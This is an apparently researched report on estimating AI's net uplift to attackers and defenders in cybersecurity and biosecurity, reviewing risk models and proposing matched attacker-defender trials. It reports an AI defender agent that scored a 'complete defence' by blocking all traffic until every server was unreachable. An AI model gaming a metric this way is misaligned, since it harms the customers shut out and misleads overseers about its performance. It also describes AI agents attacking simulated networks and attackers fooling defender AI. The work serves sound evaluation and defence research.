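In an outbreak, the value of saved time depends on when the saving comes and how fast the disease spreads. While an outbreak is growing exponentially, the number of infections after t days is

starting number × 2^(t / doubling time)

Suppose that ten people are infected at the start and the number doubles every four days.

| Response begins | Infections by then | Infections if it began four days earlier | Difference |
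|---|---|---|---|
| Day 12 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Day 20 | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| Day 28 | 1,280 | 640 | 640 |

Responding four days sooner prevents 16 times as many infections in the last row as in the first. The effect of a percentage saving in time also depends on the original delay. Responding 30% sooner means 65% fewer infections if the original delay was 20 days, but only 41% fewer if it was 10.

Even the average delay can be misleading. If health officials respond to two such outbreaks on day 20, each has 320 infections. If they respond to one on day 10 and the other on day 30, the average delay is the same, but the average number of infections is about 930. An AI that made most responses a little faster but occasionally caused a long delay could therefore do more harm than good.

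This growth eventually slows as people change their behaviour or become immune, and some small outbreaks die out on their own. The example also includes only infections that occur before the response begins. Time saved on one task helps only if it makes the response start sooner. AI summaries may have saved Japanese reviewers about eight minutes per paper, but that would make no difference if officials still met the following morning.

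For deliberate attacks, Anterola and colleagues propose the same expected-loss formula, with damage measured in casualties. They give no estimate because they found too little evidence and assigned no values to the number of attempts or the harm from each.

Attackers may also have several ways to complete a step. If there are three independent ways to obtain the material for an attack and each has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 66%. If AI helps DNA companies halve the chance that one of these ways works, the total falls only to 58%. If a screening trial found 50% fewer successful malicious orders, that figure could therefore greatly overstate the reduction in attacks.

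### Where published models get their numbers

Murray and colleagues built models of nine types of cyberattack, from simple phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability of completing the whole attack chain and the damage. The researchers first estimated these figures for a world with little or no useful AI, mainly from incident reports and other published data, and had experts review the estimates.

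They then used two sets of test problems to represent AI capability, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws). For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts estimated how each figure would change if attackers had an AI that could solve problems up to a certain difficulty. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their answers and revised them. For the other eight types of attack, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts. Finally, they drew thousands of random values from the ranges to produce a distribution for the expected loss.

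The results suggest that AI available in late 2025 increased the expected loss for seven of the nine types of attack. The two decreases may partly be errors, because the language model often narrowed the ranges it started from, which lowered the averages. For ransomware, the human experts predicted a much larger increase than the language model did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

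A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), lists uplift studies among the evidence that such models could use. For now, experts mostly rely on judgment to turn a test score into a probability. Murray and colleagues say that controlled studies would ideally measure the quantities directly, but that such studies are expensive, sometimes impossible, and cannot cover future AI.

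Anterola and colleagues rely more on tests of AI working alone. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, which they treat as a success probability of about 60%. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval runs from 26% to 88%. They estimate that public access to such a model would raise annual cybercrime losses by about $68 billion, from roughly $500 billion without AI. Their range for the $500 billion figure is $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose many of the other inputs themselves.

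Neither of these models includes defenders' use of AI in its main estimate. Murray and colleagues left it out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues set it to zero, then tested what would happen if it offset part of the harm AI adds to low-skill attacks such as phishing. With a 75% offset, the added loss falls from $68 billion to $31 billion.

Even that test could understate what defenders gain, because their AI might also prevent attacks that don't involve AI. A 12% cut to the whole $568 billion would cancel the added loss. The necessary cut in actual losses would be larger, because some of the $500 billion is spending on defence, which AI might not reduce. A modest benefit to defenders could therefore change the sign of the net estimate, but we can't tell from either model whether that benefit exists.

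Models that do include both sides have weaker evidence for their inputs. Landolt and colleagues used a panel of language models to estimate what AI adds to each side. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) represents the effectiveness of AI-assisted defence with a single parameter. A trial could help set such values only if it measured the step that the model describes.

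Some of the missing figures may already be in companies' records. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Cosandal et al., 2026) models a company's unpatched flaws as a queue and reports that this approach can estimate patching capacity from the dates the company found and fixed each flaw. Comparing those estimates before and after a randomized rollout of AI would show whether the time saved on individual tasks had shortened the period in which attackers could strike.

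## Could matched trials give a net estimate?

Two matched trials, one of attackers and one of defenders, could at best put limits on net uplift in a single scenario. To estimate it, researchers would have to set attackers against defenders on the same system, with and without AI on each side. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with people, and detecting a modest change would take thousands of contests.

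### What would have to match

Combining two trials makes sense only if the attackers in one could plausibly have faced the defenders in the other. The RAND hacking trial and Microsoft's phishing trial are a natural pair to check because they are among the largest on their respective sides and took place at about the same time.

| Feature | RAND attacker trial | Phishing trial | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
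| AI model and date | Chatbots from three companies, September 2025 to January 2026 | Unnamed model in one Microsoft product, 2025 | Similar date, different AI |
| Target system | Networks, operating systems and flawed software | Emails that Microsoft employees reported | No |
| Skill level | Novices and technical people | Professional analysts | Possibly, as these groups could meet |
| Control group | No AI | Same emails, no agent | Roughly |
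| Time limit | Eight hours | None reported; about an hour of work | No |
| Incentives | RAND's summary does not describe them | Pay for speed and accuracy | Unclear |
| Safeguards | On; half of the AI users met refusals | Product built for defence; no refusals reported | No |
| Outcome | Attack chain completed | Verdicts on emails and time taken | No |

The differences in target and outcome are enough to rule out a net estimate from this pair. The three attack chains that Aguirre and colleagues tested did not centre on phishing. AI could have made their participants far more successful without adding any emails to the queue that Bono gave his analysts, and a perfect agent for detecting phishing would not have stopped those participants. Neither trial had a live opponent, either. Nobody was monitoring the systems that the hackers attacked, and the senders of the emails could not react to the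 analysts' decisions.

The two sides in a matched trial can differ. A study of petty criminals attacking a hospital, for example, should pit novices against professional staff. The time limit should cover the same hours for both sides, because an attacker who works for eight hours gains little from the last seven if defenders respond within the first hour.

Safeguards are harder to match because attackers and defenders often make similar requests. A chatbot that refuses to explain a malicious program slows down both the analyst investigating it and the criminal who wants to copy it. Researchers should therefore give each side the version of the chatbot it could get outside the trial, even if the safeguards then differ. Incentives need similar care, because attackers who lose pay when defenders notice them will behave more cautiously than attackers paid only for breaking in.

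### Four cells on one system

A stronger design puts both sides in the same contest. Researchers set up copies of one network, randomly assign attackers and defenders to work with or without AI, and record whether the attackers reach their goal. This gives four combinations, or cells. Suppose attacks succeed at the following rates, with one cell still unknown.

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
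|---|---|---|
| **Attackers without AI** | 33% | 23% |
| **Attackers with AI** | 48% | ? |

Net uplift is the change from the cell where neither side has AI to the cell where both do. If attackers succeed 38% of the time in the unknown cell, net uplift is 5 percentage points in the attackers' favour. (This covers only the probability of success, not the number of attacks or the damage from each.)

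Two separate trials can fill in only the three known cells. An attacker trial against defenders without AI would find a 15-point rise, and a defender trial against attackers without AI would find a 10-point fall. The full calculation needs one more term:

net uplift = attackers' effect + defenders' effect + interaction

The interaction is the extra change that appears only when both sides have AI. It can reverse the answer.

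| What happens when both sides have AI | Attacks that succeed | Interaction | Net uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' AI leaves traces that defenders' AI easily recognises | 28% | −10 | −5 |
| The two effects add up | 38% | 0 | +5 |
| Attackers' AI finds ways to fool defenders' AI | 48% | +10 | +15 |

All three outcomes are consistent with the same pair of trials. Even if we assume no interaction, the net estimate depends on whether we add or multiply the two effects. Adding both percentage-point changes to the 33% baseline gives a success rate of 38%. Expressed as ratios, the attackers' AI multiplied the success rate by 1.45 and the defenders' AI multiplied it by 0.70. Applying both ratios to 33% gives 33.5%, or almost no net uplift.

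Even in the simple race model, the effects of giving AI to attackers and to defenders interact. In the four-step version, AI for defenders lowered the attackers' success rate from 17% to 8%, and AI for attackers raised it from 17% to 31%. Adding those changes together predicts 22% when both sides have AI, but the model gives 17%.

Separate trials can still set limits on net uplift if AI never hurts the side that uses it. In the example, giving defenders AI could then only lower the 48% rate, and giving attackers AI could only raise the 23% rate. The success rate when both sides have AI must therefore lie between the two, so net uplift is between −10 and +15 points. This range is wide, but such limits would be useful if one effect were tiny. If AI gave attackers only two points, for example, giving it to both sides could raise the success rate by at most two points.

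That assumption may be wrong. Bono's agent made analysts more likely to miss attacks that it had wrongly cleared. An attacker who deliberately provoked such errors could turn the defenders' AI into a weakness, and two separate trials would not detect this effect.

### How many contests would it take?

Suppose attackers succeed in 33% of contests when neither side has AI, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 38% at the usual 0.05 threshold. The number of contests needed in each cell is

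7.85 × [0.33 × 0.67 + 0.38 × 0.62] / (0.38 − 0.33)² ≈ 1,430

For a rise to 43%, it is about 365.

| | Rise to 38% | Rise to 43% |
|---|---|---|
| Contests per cell | 1,430 | 365 |
| Contests in the "neither" and "both" cells | 2,860 | 730 |
| Contests in all four cells | 5,720 | 1,460 |
| People in all four cells, one on each side | 11,440 | 2,920 |
| Hours of work if each contest lasts eight hours | 91,500 | 23,400 |

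By comparison, the eight main defender trials in security work and code review had 877 participants, and the RAND trial had 157. At $54 an hour, the wage in the DNA customer-screening study, pay alone would come to about $4.9 million to detect the smaller effect and $1.3 million to detect the larger one. One defender per network is a low assumption, since real incidents often involve a team.

Recruiting on this scale may be possible. Help Net Security reports that 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI teams registered for the NeuroGrid hacking contest. But none of those teams had to defend a system against a live opponent.

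Researchers could halve the number of contests by running only the "neither" and "both" cells. This would measure net uplift, but it wouldn't show which side gained or how an organisation without AI fares against AI-assisted attackers. Measuring the interaction requires more contests because its estimate combines the random error from all four cells. Detecting a five-point interaction would take about 2,800 contests per cell.

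Having the same people compete repeatedly would reduce the number of people needed. Suppose each attacker-defender pair met ten times on different networks, and the results within a pair had a correlation of 0.1. The two-cell trial would then need about 1,090 people instead of 5,720, but 1.9 times as many contests and so almost twice as many working hours. A more detailed outcome measure could reduce both people and hours. For example, counting the machines that attackers take over would distinguish a narrow defence from an easy one, although one machine may matter more than all the others.

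### The nearest attempts

Sperisen and colleagues called for tests with active defenders, and AI evaluators also recognise that their own tests lack them. In July 2026, AISI, the British institute that commissioned the RAND trial, noted that its simulated networks still had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts. It has said that its future tests will use defended networks. Reflection AI tested Beam, its November 2026 model, on isolated hacking puzzles and acknowledged that real attackers face active defenders.

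In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI defenders to simulated networks. An attacking agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had an hour to collect hidden flags. The table shows how many it collected when the defending agents also ran Opus 4.6.

| Defence | 6-machine network | 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One AI agent protecting a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
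| One AI agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

On the larger network, the agent achieved a complete defence for a few dollars by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which would have shut out customers too. The flag count treats this as a complete success, although a company would regard it as an outage. The table in the paper also gives only one flag count for each setup, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

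In two professional training exercises, the defending agent had administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. In one, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender, but none when there was. In the other, a simulated company network, the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45%. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents.

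These experiments resemble the bottom row of the four-cell table, where attackers have AI. But their comparison condition had no defender, while the table's has a defender without AI. No people took part on either side, so the results measure what an AI defender can do rather than how much AI helps human defenders.

*Cybersecurity AI*, the study of AI agents that attacked and defended at the same time, covers only the case where both sides have AI. Claude Sonnet 4 ran both sides in 23 matches of 15 minutes each.

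| Outcome | Share of 46 team entries |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's system | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw in its own system | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept the system fully available | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 15.2% |

Defence succeeded almost twice as often as attack under the loosest definition of success and about half as often under the strictest, although only the first difference was statistically significant. A four-cell trial therefore needs a rule, set in advance, on whether shutting down a service counts as a loss for the defenders. Otherwise, AI could appear to improve defence just by shutting services down more readily.

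A separate paper from January 2026, also called *Cybersecurity AI*, comes closer to the four-cell structure. Its researchers varied which teams' agents received strategic guidance based on game theory. The players were again AI agents, so the experiment compares AI with and without guidance.

### People against an AI attacker

In the closest recent experiment with human defenders, *Bounded Reasoning* (October 2026), Aref, Wei and Mandayam asked 80 people to protect a simulated cloud system with six points that an intruder could attack. In each of 40 rounds, the player chose one point to defend while a computer program chose one to attack. The program learned from the results of earlier rounds.

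Forty players saw the possible payoffs and the result of each round. The other 40 also saw forecasts calculated from a model of the attacker. Players with forecasts protected an average of 85.9% of the data by value, compared with 85.3% for those without, a difference of 0.6 percentage points (95% interval −0.6 to 1.9).

AI help could still be useful to defenders despite this result. Aref and colleagues calculate that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was large, about 0.63 standard deviations, and that detecting an effect of 0.3 would need about 175 people per group. The players weren't randomly assigned, because each one chose between two job listings on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They worked in software and IT, but the study did not recruit security analysts.

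Skill also could not change the score much, because the attacker could damage only one of the six points per round and most of the data was safe whatever the player did. If both sides had chosen at random, the average score would have been 86.1%, slightly higher than either group's. The real attacker became less random over time and so was probably harder to stop, so the players may have done better than chance in later rounds.

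The experiment had no human attackers and no condition in which attackers lacked AI, so it couldn't have measured net uplift even with more players. Aref and colleagues also caution that the two versions of the game they compared differed in more than whether players had assistance. They suggest a follow-up that randomly assigns professional defenders, which would be a much better test of defender uplift.

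Military exercises might be a cheaper place to run a full trial, since they already bring together skilled people and simulated networks. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an exercise in Estonia in November 2026 that included AI agents. Organisers may not want to withhold AI from half the participants, because the purpose of an exercise is to train people. They could instead offer everyone a turn with AI, in random order.

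### Organisations without AI

Even a perfect four-cell trial would not give a general figure for net uplift, because many organisations won't have the AI that the trial's defenders used. Murphy and Stone call organisations that are slow to improve their security "trailing-edge". They cite British government figures showing that only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. They also argue that such companies tend to increase spending after an attack has already done damage.

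The four cells can partly answer this objection, because they include defenders without AI. If all attackers have AI and a share u of organisations use it for defence, the average success rate is

u × (rate when both have AI) + (1 − u) × (rate when only attackers have AI)

In the most favourable version of the earlier example, attackers succeed 28% of the time when both sides have AI and 48% when only attackers do. If a share u of organisations use AI, the average success rate is (48 − 20u)%, which is below the original 33% only when u is more than three-quarters. In the version where the effects add together, the rate would still be 38% even if every organisation used AI.

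This calculation assumes that attackers choose targets at random. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists choosing whom to strike, and when, as one of attackers' advantages. At 80% adoption, the average in the favourable example is 32%, slightly better than before AI. If half of all attacks fell on the 20% of organisations without AI, the average would be 38%. A contest with assigned opponents and a scheduled start can't measure this choice, so researchers would need data on which organisations real attackers target.

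Organisations that do adopt AI may use it on only some of their systems. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that running the best AI across everything an attacker might target could become too expensive, while an attacker can afford to use it on one weak point. A contest on a small network, where the defender's AI can watch every machine, would not show this problem. Researchers could reproduce it by giving each side a fixed AI budget and giving the defenders more machines than their budget can cover.

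### How many networks?

A trial with thousands of contests on one network would produce a precise estimate for that network, but the estimate might not apply to others. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a smaller model defended the 6-machine and 30-machine networks as well as Opus 4.6 did. When the smaller model defended in the simulated company exercise, however, the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

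How people set up the AI can matter as much as the network. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, a June 2026 account of using frontier models in government cyber defence, concludes that how teams used a model mattered more than which model they chose. The strongest results came from giving models narrow tasks within a structured process. If that holds more widely, a trial's result might apply to other good models used in the same way, but not to the same model used by a team that just opens a chat window.

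Researchers could address this by sampling many networks and setups. Suppose net uplift varies between networks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten randomly chosen networks, the 95% interval for the average would extend at least 7 points either side, however many contests researchers ran on each. With 40 networks, it would extend about 3 points either side. Spreading 2,860 contests over 40 networks would therefore give a better estimate for organisations in general than running them all on one, though building 40 realistic networks would add to the cost.

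### Opponents and models that change

Attackers and defenders learn from each other, so a single contest measures only their first encounter. Aref and colleagues found that automated defenders were ahead of people in rounds 11–20 and behind them in the last 20 rounds. The gaps were small and could be due to chance, but an average over all 40 rounds would have hidden them. A trial could have the same opponents meet several times, let both sides study each meeting before the next, and report the results of each separately. This would capture only a few days of adaptation, while criminals may spend months looking for a weakness in a popular security product.

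AI models may also change before researchers publish, as happened with the RAND trial. Companies can update existing models as well as release new ones. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed, in three of ten attempts, a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

If the defenders are live, unlike RAND's passive targets, researchers can reuse only the contests in which neither side had AI. Live defenders respond to what the attacker's AI does, so a recording of someone defending against last year's AI can't replace a person defending against this year's. Researchers would have to recruit people again to update the contests in which only one side had AI.

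Updating the "both" cell could become much cheaper if agents replace people on both sides. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an agent that controlled every machine cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per session. At those prices, 1,430 contests would cost roughly $1,900 to $9,200 for the defender's AI, plus the cost of the attacker's. Researchers could run new agents against each other every few months and compare the results with those stored from contests between people.

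Such a comparison would measure the effect of replacing people as well as helping them. That fits the definition of net uplift, which compares harm with and without AI, no matter who does the work. It would be less useful to a security team that plans to keep its analysts. To cover both, each side would need three versions: people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. This makes nine cells, eight of which still involve people, and 12,870 contests at 1,430 per cell. Tang and colleagues ran agents alongside a human hacking contest on the same puzzles, which involved no live opponents. Agents facing live opponents would need separate contests.

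### Is there an ethical pair in biology?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Nobody could ethically test this by having one team release a dangerous pathogen and another try to contain it. Chan and colleagues also warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from different types of study, such as written tests and laboratory work. Comparing a laboratory trial of novices with a trial of outbreak investigators would therefore not produce a net estimate.

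DNA ordering is the most promising harmless substitute, because a customer and a screener act on the same order. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as a critical control point between a design on a computer and a physical organism. A synthesis company and a research team could agree to treat certain harmless sequences as forbidden during a trial. Participants posing as customers would try to order them, and screeners would decide whether to approve each order, without the company needing to ship anything. Some people in each group would have AI, and others wouldn't.

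Detecting a rise in wrongly approved orders from 33% to 43% would again take about 365 test orders per cell, or 1,460 in total. If one order in ten were a test, the screeners would have to assess 14,600 orders. The earlier screening study implies 15.6 minutes per customer, so this would take about 3,800 hours, a sixth of the time the equivalent hacking contests would need. The estimate leaves out the time participants spend preparing their orders, and it would rise if the same few screeners made most of the decisions.

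Such a trial would mainly test identity checks and cover stories. It could not show whether AI helps someone disguise a dangerous sequence, because the forbidden sequences would be harmless ones on an agreed list. Participants would also face no risk of prison, so they might tell bolder lies than a real attacker would. A cover story that gets a harmless order approved could also work for a dangerous one, so the researchers would have to share successful methods with screening companies and leave the details out of their paper.

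Even a clear result would cover only one step of an attack, but it could show whether AI makes this check easier or harder to pass, which would help a company decide whether to adopt it.

A pair of trials is harder to justify for outbreaks. Public-health teams could safely investigate simulated outbreaks with and without AI. But the attackers' trial would require participants to plan an outbreak that escapes notice, and a good plan would be dangerous even if nobody in the trial intended to use it.
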